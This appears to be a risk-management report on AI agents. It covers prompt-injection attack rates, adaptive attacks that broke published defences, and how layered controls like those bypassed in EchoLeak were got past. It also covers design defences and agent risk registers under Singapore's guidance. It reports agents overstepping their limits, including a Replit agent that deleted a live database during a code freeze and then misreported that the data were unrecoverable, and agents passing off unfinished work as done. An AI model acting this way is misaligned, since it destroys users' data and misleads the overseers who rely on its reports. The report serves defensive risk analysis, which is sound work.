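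SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A website that asks for a surname might paste the visitor's answer into a command that searches the customer table. If the visitor types SQL instead of a name, the database may run it and return the whole table. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which send the command and the surname to the database separately. The database then treats whatever the visitor types as a surname.

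A language model has no separate channel for data. It receives the developer's instructions, the worker's question and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. Developers can mark the email as data, train the model to give it less weight, or try to detect attacks. David C objects that all these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one internally. Blocking known phrases is especially weak, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

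David C therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged component that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. The clerk in the invoice fraud was also a confused deputy, and the manufacturer dealt with this by giving her a rule about phone calls. A model can also follow a rule nearly all the time, but an outsider can keep looking for wording that makes it break the rule.

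David C says only that it is "very possible" that developers will never fully stop prompt injection, which falls short of a proof. A fair objection is that the internal boundary doesn't matter if the failure rate is low enough. A model that fell for one attack in a billion would be safe for most offices, so the failure rate has to be measured. For a risk owner, prompt injection remains for now a residual risk that no product removes, and an organisation that can't tolerate it may have to do the job without a language model.

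### A 1% chance, a hundred times

Failure rates per attempt sound reassuring until one counts the attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so an attacker can easily make 100 attempts.

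But real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on the model, which Anthropic released in late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100, whereas the formula predicts 38% and 99%.

The main reason is that targets differ. If one assistant in 100 is vulnerable to every attack and the other 99 to none, the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who picks one assistant at random and tries 100 times also has only a 1% chance of success, because the later attempts repeat the result of the first. A long run of failures is a sign that the target is hard to attack.

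Other effects are harder to put into a formula. An attacker who learns from failures does better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, but a defender who notices the failures can block him. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because an attacker will probably have to refine his method. The attacker can also send the same email to a thousand inboxes. An email that works on one assistant may work on most of them, as a printed pattern may work on most of a fleet of vehicles.

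The newest models do much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, includes a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with AI developers and UK and US government institutes. The benchmark contains 1,804 attacks from public competitions across 37 scenarios.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
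| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's failures were mostly in tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen. No attacks succeeded in tasks where it works through tools, which are the closest to the work of an assistant that searches mail.

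Gray Swan fixed these attacks in advance, though, picking ones that had worked on several models, and nobody adjusted them to beat Fable 5.1. The benchmark also changes over time. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave the attack success rate against Opus 5 as 2.0% after 15 attempts. By September, Gray Swan had added new scenarios and 670 new attacks, and the rate for the same model was 4.8%.

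### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) showed how much testing defences against fixed attacks can mislead. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took 12 published defences and designed attacks specifically for each. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection, and the other two dealt with jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers.

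In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed messages, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the best messages to write the next batch. The researchers also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
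| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter messages with a separate model | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters messages with a separate model | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

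The standard fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. An analyst who copied those figures into a risk register would have understated the risk by a factor of almost 50 or more.

The conditions favoured the attackers, who had plenty of computing power and, when attacking filters, could see how confident the filter was about each message. Somebody who emails a stranger's assistant cannot see this. But the people in the competition often had little information about the system and still beat every defence. On a selection of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having because they stop careless and opportunistic attackers.

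Developers have since begun to train and test against attackers that improve. In July 2026 OpenAI introduced an automated attacker that learns by playing against its models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the latest models had already saturated the usual tests. The results are better for direct attacks, where the user types the injection, than for the indirect attacks that threaten an office assistant. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives failure rates for GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones. For its successor, GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI reported 97.13% robustness to indirect attacks in October (Cross, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, 2026), which implies a failure rate of 2.87%.

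Anthropic's tests with an adaptive attacker have had mixed results. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. In September, the attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in only two of 14 such scenarios after 200 attempts each, although the two tests may not have been identical.

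In coding tasks Fable 5.1 did far worse. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts and in 31 of 40 scenarios. If those attempts had been independent, Shade would have succeeded in all 40. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and this version succeeded in 56.87% of attempts and in 38 scenarios. Anthropic regards this as a stress test, because the attacker practises on the same scenarios used in the test, while a real attacker doesn't know the system and risks discovery with each attempt.

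Independent testers also get different results from developers. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security vendor PromptArmor, hides attacks in long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. Attacks succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4% against Grok 4.5. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded in 33.3% of cases, compared with 3.77% in OpenAI's own tests.

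The figures vary just as widely for a single model. Those below are for Claude Opus 5 without filters specific to prompt injection, unless the table gives another configuration or the source doesn't specify one.

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Browser, 129 scenarios, reported in July as a result in Anthropic's own software | 0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | 0.4% |
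| Browser, 110 scenarios, September | 2.09% |
| Coding, older version of Shade | 2.68% |
| Office tasks, FrontierBreach (configuration not given) | 10.0% |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade, with filters | 18.21% |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 90.93% |

The engineering firm needs one figure for its register, so it uses the 10% from the office tasks, which most closely match its scenario. Its expected loss is then €10,000 a year. The true figure could well be lower, because PromptArmor has a commercial reason to find high rates and tested models rather than Microsoft's finished product. It could also be higher if a competitor studied Copilot for months, as Aim's researchers did. The firm should record the test and its date beside the 10%, as the fleet owner should for q.

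### Filters that fail together

Suppliers usually answer such figures by adding layers. If three filters each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, the share that passes all three is

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.1%

If all three filters miss the same attacks, the share that gets through is 10%, and the second and third filters add nothing. The true share normally lies between the two extremes, and the firm's estimate of its expected loss ranges from €100 to €10,000 depending on where it falls. Similar filters are likely to be close to the 10% end. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still got through when they combined several guardrails.

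Anthropic's results show that a filter's value depends on the model it protects. The company uses "probes", which inspect incoming material for injected instructions before the model acts on it. Against the stronger version of Shade, the probes cut the attack success rate for Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, about a fifth of its original level. For Claude Sonnet 5, which is more resistant to these attacks, they cut the rate from 19.47% to 15.76%, about four fifths of its original level. The probes probably tended to miss the same attacks that were subtle enough to succeed against Sonnet 5. An analyst who assumed the probes would cut Sonnet 5's rate by the same proportion as Opus 5's would have predicted a rate of about 4%.

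Layers of defence can weaken each other. Fable 5.1 has a safety classifier that is meant to stop criminals from using the model for hacking. When the classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the coding tests with the original Shade attacker, the older model served 95% of the requests that received a valid answer, and every successful injection was against it. None of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, though those requests may have been easier, since the classifier had diverted the rest. Even so, a control against one threat sent most requests to a model that was less resistant to another. Anthropic is working on this interaction.

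The most successful combination so far is Anthropic's "auto mode", which uses the probes to check incoming content and a classifier to check outgoing actions. In the September browser test, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in any of 110 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. By the rule of three (3 divided by the number of cases), the failure rate could still be as high as 2.7% of such scenarios. The attacks were also written against an older model, Opus 4.7, and not against auto mode.

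EchoLeak shows another weakness of layered controls, one that doesn't depend on the layers using similar models. The three controls it bypassed were different enough that an engineer might reasonably have treated them as independent, but the researchers could look for a gap in each one separately. Suppose that one wording in ten passes the classifier, one link format in ten passes the link filter and one address in ten passes the approved list. An attacker who sees only whether the whole attack worked needs about 1,000 tries on average. An attacker who has his own subscription and can test each control separately needs about ten tries per control, or 30 in total. After that, the attack works every time until somebody repairs one of the gaps.

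### Limiting what a successful injection can do

Another approach is to assume that some injections will succeed and to design the assistant to limit the harm they can do. The developer Simon Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as a case of the "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a channel through which data can leave. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so removing any one of them prevents the theft even if the model follows the injected instructions.

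For an office assistant, each removal costs something different:

- Without private data, the assistant can summarise a customer's complaint but can't compare it with the contract.
- Without untrusted content, it can search the firm's own documents but has to ignore mail from customers and suppliers.
- Without an outgoing channel, it can read everything and answer the worker, but it can't send messages, open web addresses or show images from outside.

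Closing the outgoing channel is the least disruptive option for most office work, but it is easy to get wrong, as the approved Teams service showed. David C reports a related rule that Willison worked out with Baibhav Bista. When a model processes a message, it keeps only the privileges of the person who sent it. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no more access to the tender folder than the stranger has.

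The trifecta covers data theft but not deception. An email could make the assistant falsely tell the accounts department that a supplier has new bank details. The assistant sends nothing outside the company, but a clerk who believes its summary sends the money to the attacker. The manufacturer's phone call would still help against that.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), keeps all three ingredients but separates control from data. Suppose a worker asks the assistant to send the delivery date in the project plan to the supplier who emailed this morning. A planning model receives only this request and writes a short program that finds the email, takes the sender's address, finds the date in the plan and sends the date to that address. A reading model extracts the address and the date from the documents, but it has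 no tools, so it can't act. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where every value came from, and checks each action against rules such as "tender prices never leave the firm".

Instructions hidden in the supplier's email can make the reading model return a wrong date or address. They can't add a step that opens the tender folder, because the planning model wrote the program before the email was read. This design is closer to the separate channel of a parameterised query than any of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, which all rely on a model resisting the attack or on software recognising it. The guarantee still depends on correct software and sensible rules, and the design would not stop a false summary. Microsoft's comparable design, FIDES, also controls the flow of information by fixed rules, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

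### What the restrictions cost

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of office-like jobs for agents, compared with 84% for the same kind of system without the protection. It also typically used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive. Someone has to write and maintain the rules, and if they are too strict, the worker has to approve one action after another. The design fits some requests badly, such as "Do what the client asks in her email", because the system can't make a plan until something has read the email.

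The engineering firm can't rebuild Copilot, so it has to choose what the assistant may read. Suppose it takes the tender folder out of the assistant's reach, after which the worst leak would cost €50,000 and not €1 million. The expected annual loss is then

0.10 × 0.10 × €50,000 = €500

compared with €10,000 before. But the 20 people who prepare tenders each lose about ten minutes a day that the assistant used to save them. At €50 an hour and 220 working days, this costs the firm about €37,000 a year, almost four times the €9,500 it gains. On these figures the restriction pays for itself only if an attempt has a better than 39% chance of succeeding. That is well above the 10% from the office benchmark and below the 50% that applied while EchoLeak worked.

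A firm that goes by expected losses would leave the folder open and question Microsoft closely about outgoing channels. If the directors have decided that they can't bear a single loss of €1 million, they have to close the folder anyway and accept the lost time.

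## Agents that act inside a company: Singapore's worked examples

The engineering firm's assistant finds information and reports it to a worker. An agent can also act on what it finds, for example by changing a database, publishing a web page or opening a customer's account. It can therefore do damage inside the company within seconds, using permissions the company gave it.

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) released *Securing Agentic AI* on 17 June 2026, after a public consultation. It is an addendum to the agency's 2024 guidelines on AI security, and following it is voluntary. It works through three examples: a web development system that a company buys as a service, an in-house system that signs up new clients, and an automated fraud detection system.

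The analyst maps the workflow, sets the system's level of autonomy, lists its capabilities, marks the points where a threat source could interfere, and chooses controls for those points. CSA says the addendum helps owners identify risks and gives them controls. Neither task produces a statement of residual risk. For that, owners need the 2024 guidelines, whose four-step procedure ends with evaluating the residual risk and deciding whether to accept it.

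### What a workflow map can cover

A workflow map shows each step the system takes and the data that passes between steps. CSA combines it with taint tracing, which follows untrusted data through the system. If an agent reads a stranger's web page, the page is tainted, and so is any code the agent writes after reading it, including any database command in that code. Where tainted data can reach a tool that deletes records or makes payments, the analyst puts a control between the data and the tool.

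The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore (AmChamSG) commented on the draft in December 2025. Its *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025) praises taint tracing but asks how companies should detect tainted flows without building expensive new systems. It also asks for help defining trust and criticality, which vary between industries. These are fair questions, because the quality of the map depends on how well the company decides which sources to trust.

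The difficulty also grows with autonomy. Harang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) distinguish four levels in *Agentic autonomy levels and security*. At the lowest level, one request produces one answer. At the second, the system calls a model several times in a fixed order. At the third, the model chooses between options at set points. At the highest, the model decides freely which tools to use and when to stop.

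A fixed sequence of five steps has one path, and three decision points with two options each give eight. An analyst can check all the paths in either case. An agent that can choose any of six tools at each of 20 steps has 6²⁰ possible paths, or more than three quadrillion. The analyst can still diagram the six tools and the data they access, but she can't examine every order in which the agent might use them.

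### Listing what the agent can do

CSA takes its list of capabilities from a framework by GovTech Singapore, the agency that builds the government's digital services. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) defines a capability as an action a system can carry out by itself with its tools and resources, and sorts 13 capabilities into three groups.

| Group | Capabilities |
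|---|---|
| Cognitive | Planning, delegating to other agents, choosing tools |
| Interaction | Conversation, handling images and sound, official communication, business transactions, internet search, operating a computer through its screen, using other programs' interfaces |
| Operational | Running code, managing files and data, managing systems |

Khoo and colleagues prefer to analyse capabilities rather than tools because many tools can do the same job and one tool can do many jobs. A company could switch search providers without changing what its agent can do, while a single connection to a code repository might let the agent read and change code. They also think people without security training find it easier to reason about actions.

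A more basic advantage is that a company can find out what an agent can do by looking at its tools and permissions, and can check by trying them. It can't look up what might go wrong in the same way, because that depends on future tasks, attackers, and behaviour that the developers haven't seen yet.

The framework derives risks from capabilities by combining an element of the system, a way of failing and the type of harm that results. The 20 elements are the 13 capabilities, four components such as the model and its memory, and three aspects of the design such as access controls. With three ways of failing and nine types of harm, that makes 540 combinations. Many make no sense, and the register printed with the paper lists 46 risks.

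Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support. This keeps the register short enough to use, but the company adds a new kind of failure only after it has harmed someone or a researcher has demonstrated it. Until then the company counts its risk as zero, which is the first of the five assumptions behind the residual risk calculation.

Combinations of capabilities also create risk. An agent with seven capabilities has 21 pairs, and some pairs are riskier than either capability alone. For example, if an agent can both search the internet and change files, a stranger's web page could lead it to delete a file. Khoo and colleagues mention such interactions as a common source of residual risk, along with filters that don't recognise new attacks. Listing capabilities makes the search for failures more orderly but doesn't replace it.

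### A web development agent, step by step

Khoo and colleagues apply their framework to "Vibe Coder", a hypothetical product much like the web development system in CSA's first example. A user with no technical training describes an app. The agent writes the code, runs it, shows a preview and then publishes the app to a staging environment, a copy of the live system used for testing.

Suppose a retailer buys such a service to maintain its online shop, and an employee asks for a new page where customers can return goods. The risks and controls below come from the draft register. The last column gives a plausible residual risk for each set of controls.

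| Step | Capability | Risk | Controls | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the work | Planning | The plan ignores an obvious safety constraint | Explicit constraints in every plan; stress tests before launch | A plan that states the constraints and breaks them later |
| Look up instructions online | Internet search | A web page contains instructions for the agent | Input filters; structured search services | Attacks the filters don't recognise |
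| Write and run code | Running code | The code is faulty or insecure | Isolated environment without network access; code scanners | Mistakes that scanners can't see, such as refunding the wrong customer |
| Change the database | Managing files and data | The agent deletes or overwrites records | No write access unless needed; human approval; saved versions | Deletions that a person approves; changes made since the last saved version |
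| Publish to staging | Managing systems | The agent changes a setting it should have left alone | Upper and lower limits on changes | Bad settings within the limits |

The retailer doesn't run this agent, so it shares responsibility for these controls with the supplier, as the tax agency did with its hosted model. The retailer can decide which passwords to hand over and whether the agent may touch the live shop. It probably can't see how the supplier separates one customer's data from another's, or whether the filters work.

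Khoo and colleagues rate the fourth risk, deletion, 3 out of 5 for impact and 4 out of 5 for likelihood. A cautious hypothetical company treats every risk that scores at least 3 on both as relevant and has to add controls for it. For Vibe Coder, Khoo and colleagues count 48 applicable risks before this filter and 25 relevant ones after it. The printed register contains two fewer applicable risks than they count, so the totals are only a rough guide.

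A weakness of the filter is that a risk has to reach both thresholds. A failure that would ruin the company but seems unlikely, with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2, therefore needs no further controls. Cox's objections to risk matrices also apply.

The impact rating for deletion also already assumes a control: it is 3 because the app never leaves the staging environment. If the agent can reach the live database by some other route, the rating is wrong. Khoo and colleagues say that evaluating residual risk is crucial, but both of their worked examples stop once the team knows which controls to adopt, so the team never rates the deletion risk again.

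The retailer can do this last step itself. Suppose the agent carries out 1,000 tasks a year and destroys the order records once in 5,000 tasks. Rebuilding the records from emails and bank statements costs €150,000. An hourly backup reduces the loss to €2,000, and an employee who has to approve destructive changes stops 80% of the bad ones.

| Controls | Losses of data per year | Cost of each | Expected annual loss |
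|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | €150,000 | €30,000 |
| Human approval | 0.04 | €150,000 | €6,000 |
| Hourly backup | 0.2 | €2,000 | €400 |
| Both | 0.04 | €2,000 | €80 |

Most of the inputs are guesses, and the failure rate is the least reliable. The retailer would need 15,000 tasks without an accident, which would take 15 years, to show with 95% confidence that the agent destroys data in no more than one task in 5,000. A survey by a company that sells security for agents wouldn't help much, because it would count firms that remember an incident rather than failures per task, and the company would profit from a high number.

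The backup is the better purchase even if the estimated failure rate is badly wrong. At one failure in 500 tasks, the expected loss is €4,000 with the backup alone and €60,000 with approval alone. Khoo and colleagues seem to agree about the priority, because they class saved versions as a fundamental requirement and human approval one level below. But the agent must not be able to delete the backups. If its password also opens them, the loss rises from €2,000 back to €150,000.

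### The deleted database at Replit

The likelihood score of 4 out of 5 refers to a real case. In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, which sells a coding service of this kind. Fortune's *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a code freeze, when it was supposed to leave the system alone. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data, but he did.

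The incident involved no attacker. The agent had permission to delete live data, and only an instruction restrained it. Such an instruction works only as long as the model follows it, although people often call it a control. If the database software had refused delete commands during the freeze, the agent couldn't have deleted the data, however it interpreted the instruction.

The same goes for human approval. The system let the agent carry out the deletion without Lemkin's agreement. Approval would have counted as a control only if separate software had held the command until he pressed a button.

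Segmentation would have worked best, because with separate development and live databases, the same mistake would have destroyed only test data. Khoo and colleagues assume this separation when they give deletion an impact of 3. After the incident, Replit's chief executive announced an automatic separation of the two databases, better ways of restoring data, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

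A log wouldn't have prevented the incident, but Lemkin could have used it afterwards to see what had happened and when. The agent falsely stated that the data were gone, and a user who believed it might have given up on the restore. An operator therefore needs a record that the agent doesn't write, such as the database's own log and a list of existing backups.

The case is weaker evidence about likelihood. Khoo and colleagues cite it to support their second-highest rating, but add that such failures are relatively rare and hard to reproduce. One well-publicised failure doesn't give a failure rate without the number of tasks Replit's agents completed safely, and Huwyler's incident counts have the same limitation.

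### When people have to approve the agent's decisions

Human approval is harder to rely on in CSA's other two examples. The client onboarding system is in-house, so its owner is better able than the retailer to inspect the logs, change the permissions and decide what the agent may read. But the retailer could keep its agent off the open web for many tasks, while an onboarding agent has to read documents from people the bank doesn't know yet.

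Suppose a bank receives 300 applications a day and a proper check takes ten minutes. Checking them all would take 50 hours of staff time a day, which is the work the agent was meant to save, so the bank will want staff to check only the doubtful cases. If the agent decides which cases are doubtful, a forged document that deceives it can also keep the application from reaching staff. The bank should instead select cases using facts the agent can't alter, such as the type of account, and add a random sample.

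The bank could also let the agent only propose new accounts, and have ordinary software open them after confirming that the identity and sanctions checks had taken place. The register of Khoo and colleagues includes the same kind of control for business transactions, where the agent may only propose a transaction and a separate program executes it. A deceived agent couldn't skip the bank's checks, but it could still submit a false name that passes both.

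The harm from a wrongly opened account is also fairly easy to limit. The bank can cap transfers in the first month and freeze the account later, so its initial decision doesn't have to be perfect.

Fraud detection is harder because there is no time to hold a meeting about a card payment. If a payment company handles a million payments a day and its system flags one in 1,000, staff have 1,000 cases to review. At five minutes each, this is about 83 hours of work, or one day's work for 11 people. An attacker could then make 9,000 small payments that look odd enough to be flagged. The same 11 people would have 30 seconds for each case, with the serious fraud mixed in among the small payments.

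The security organisation OWASP calls this threat "Overwhelming Human in the Loop", and the addendum's draft called for "adequate human oversight" to counter it. AmChamSG asks how a company can tell what is adequate, above all for irreversible decisions, and how oversight can work when agents decide so quickly. It suggests regular penetration tests, especially after software changes.

Measuring the reviewers as well as the agent would help. The payment company could slip a few known frauds into the queue each week and count how many the staff catch, first on a normal day and then during a simulated flood. If they catch 90% on a normal day and 20% during the flood, the analyst should use 20% as the catch rate for a scenario in which the attacker can cause a flood.

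The rest depends on what the company can undo. If it holds a payment by mistake, it can still release it, though the delay annoys the customer. So the system can hold suspicious payments automatically, and people are needed mainly to release them. Releasing money deserves a slow check, particularly when the company can't recover it.

### A hijacked internal tool

Cryptocurrency transfers are usually of this kind. Suppose a gang plans to steal from a cryptocurrency exchange. It holds sham job interviews to get an employee's login, then uses the login to take control of the exchange's internal AI tool.

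Most of this scenario belongs in a conventional risk register. Banks know about false recruiters and stolen logins, and the controls against them are the same with or without an AI tool. This is consistent with a discussion paper by CSA and the research organisation FAR.AI, also called *Securing Agentic AI*, which describes conventional controls as necessary but not sufficient for agents.

The tool itself needs a different kind of entry, based on its permissions. Companies tend to rate an internal assistant by its purpose, so one that helps staff find documents or write code seems harmless. But if an attacker takes over an assistant that can read passwords or approve a change to the payment software, the attacker could, at worst, misuse anything those passwords and that software control. The analyst should therefore estimate the impact as if the most hostile person she can think of were using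 the tool.

Limiting the tool's permissions would still help, because it reduces what the hijacker gets. Logging would help less, since the hijacker's actions appear under the tool's own name and may resemble its normal work. In their register, Khoo and colleagues recommend that each agent have its own verifiable identity and share no passwords. Investigators could then tell which tool acted, but not that someone else was controlling it, because the tool's identity would be genuine.

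Human approval helps much more if the approver sees the real transaction on a separate device than if she sees a summary that the hijacked tool wrote.

### The agent as a threat source

In the exchange example, people use an AI tool against its owner, but the deletion at Replit involved no attacker. An analyst who correctly marked every point where, as CSA puts it, "threat actors could potentially exploit vulnerabilities" could still miss the deletion.

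Some of the material behind the addendum covers the agent itself as a source of risk. Khoo and colleagues list agent failure as one of three failure modes, and they include misalignment, where the agent pursues something other than what its users want. OWASP's list of threats to agents includes deceptive behaviour and rogue agents. But a workflow map directs attention to where outside data comes in, with the agent in the middle as the thing to be protected.

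NIST's categories can cover an agent, since they include accidents and equipment failure. But unlike a broken disk, an agent may look for another way to finish its task. If it lacks permission for one command, it may try another or use a password it finds in a file, even without a malicious aim. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation compromised systems at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

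An agent is more like an insider. Companies already assume that an employee with valid access might misuse it, so they limit permissions, separate duties and keep logs that the employee can't edit. All of these controls can be applied to agents too.

The retailer can write the scenario in the usual form: "The web development agent destroys order records by means of its own database permissions, causing lost sales." Some controls in the register depend on the agent's cooperation, such as stating its role and limits in its instructions or requiring it to include safety constraints in its plans. These controls are useful against misunderstandings, but the analyst should give them no credit in a scenario where the agent is the threat source, because the agent may ignore them.

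Other controls apply whatever the agent does. They include a list of commands that the system refuses to run, an isolated environment without network access, and versions that the agent can't delete. Their strength still depends on the agent's skill, because a better agent is more likely to find any flaw in the isolated environment. A test with last year's model is therefore weak evidence of how well the controls will work with this year's. The retailer may not know when its supplier changes the model, so the contract should require notice.

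For a single deleted table, it is fair to object that this treats an ordinary software error as something exotic. The retailer can decide to buy a backup without knowing the agent's motives. Those motives start to matter when the residual risk depends on the agent's own reports or on the agent staying within limits that nothing enforces, which is common in systems where agents check other agents' work.

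### Agents that fail together

Many companies use one agent to write code, another to test it and a third to review the result. This looks like separation of duties, and an analyst might multiply the failure rates as if the three were independent. Suppose each agent passes off failed work as finished 2% of the time. The chance that all three do so on the same task would be

0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0008%

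or eight tasks in a million.

As with the office assistant's filters, this figure is far too low if the failures are linked. Khoo and colleagues' register includes feedback loops, in which agents reinforce each other's decisions or errors. For example, a reviewing agent might see another agent cheat by getting credit for unfinished work, and then do the same.

If the first of the three agents cheats 2% of the time, and we assume that each of the next two then follows with a probability of 40%, the chance that all three cheat is

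0.02 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.32%

This is 400 times the first figure. A company with 10,000 tasks a year would have 32 such failures a year instead of one about every 12 years. The 40% is an assumption, and a company would have to test its own agents to replace it. At 90%, the result would be 1.6%.

The register's controls for systems with several agents include fixed message formats, which software checks before an agent reads a message, and circuit breakers that stop the system when failures begin to multiply. A format check won't catch this kind of cheating, because "all tests passed" is correctly formatted whether or not it is true. A circuit breaker won't catch it either, because it counts failures and a successful cheat is recorded as a success.

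The retailer would do better to have ordinary software run the tests and to keep the result where no agent can change it. It could also stop the reviewing agent from seeing how the others worked, so that it can't copy them, though this would also hide context that a reviewer sometimes needs. A person could check a random sample of finished tasks. If 0.32% of tasks are bad, the sample has to include about 935 tasks for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one. If the analyst had relied on the eight-in-a-million figure, she would have concluded that checking a sample of that size wasn't worthwhile.

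## A general-purpose model that criminals may use: estimating damage to others

When the web development agent deleted records, the retailer suffered the loss and could decide whether a backup was worth its price. A general-purpose language model, by contrast, may work exactly as its developer intended while a customer uses it to break into somebody else's computers. The developer loses nothing in the attack and may collect a subscription fee from the attacker.

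Here the threat source is a criminal, the model is one of the criminal's tools, and the asset belongs to a company that may never have dealt with the model's developer. The analyst has to estimate uplift, the increase in an attacker's success, speed or scale from using the model.

### Who bears the risk and who accepts it

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Its own loss figures would cover lawsuits, fines and lost customers, which FAIR counts as secondary losses, but these bear little relation to what the victims lose. A small firm whose files a gang has encrypted usually can't tell whether the gang used a model, let alone which one, so it has no developer to sue. Fines are small too. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that a large developer in California risks a fine of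 up to $1 million each time it violates its own published safety framework. One ransomware attack costs a small company roughly the same amount.

Competing models can also make each developer's contribution look small. If five comparable models are on sale and withdrawing any one would only send criminals to the other four, each developer can truthfully report that its own contribution is close to zero, even though the five together account for the whole increase in crime.

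NIST's guide counts harm to other organisations as an impact, so the developer has to include it in the estimate. That doesn't by itself entitle the developer's managers to accept the risk. The finance director could accept the risk of invoice fraud because the money belonged to the company. When strangers bear the risk, a public body often decides how much is acceptable. For example, US aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. No authoritative and generally accepted limit like this exists for AI-assisted cyberattacks.

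### A six-step method

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) propose a way to quantify such damage in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They work at SaferAI, which studies how AI developers manage risk.

The analysts first choose scenarios by combining lists of attackers, targets and types of attack. This gives 560 combinations in their cyber example, and they keep a few that are realistic and representative.

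Next they break each scenario into four parameters:

attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

This is close to FAIR, except that it splits the frequency in two, because AI could both attract new criminals and let existing ones work faster. The analysts also break down the chance of success by attack step. Individual steps are easier to estimate, but if experts picture different attack routes, the product of their estimates may not correspond to any possible attack.

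The third step is to estimate a baseline, the damage attackers would do without significant use of AI. It comes from crime statistics, case reports and expert review. To test the review, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one expert, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the team tested only one reviewer.

For the fourth step, the analysts need indicators of what a model can do. Incident reports are scarce, and controlled studies of people working with and without a model are expensive and soon out of date. The analysts therefore use benchmarks in which current models still fail many of the tasks.

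In the fifth step, experts link the benchmark to the parameters. They answer questions such as "If this is the hardest task the model can reliably solve, how likely is the gang to get in?" for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each question, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range.

Finally, a computer combines the answers in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. The result is a simulated distribution of losses, as in the fleet case, but its 95th percentile describes how high the average yearly damage might be, given the experts' uncertainty, whereas the fleet's 95% value at risk described a bad year. A single disastrous year could exceed this percentile, and the team recommends modelling such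 extremes separately.

### Nine kinds of attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. It grades attackers on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5).

| Attacker | Attack | Target |
|---|---|---|
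| Amateur (OC1) | Phishing and altered invoices | Small and medium-sized firms |
| One to three criminals (OC2) | Data theft with bought passwords | Clinics, law firms, regional banks |
| One to three criminals (OC2) | Phishing to obtain logins for sale | Small and medium-sized firms |
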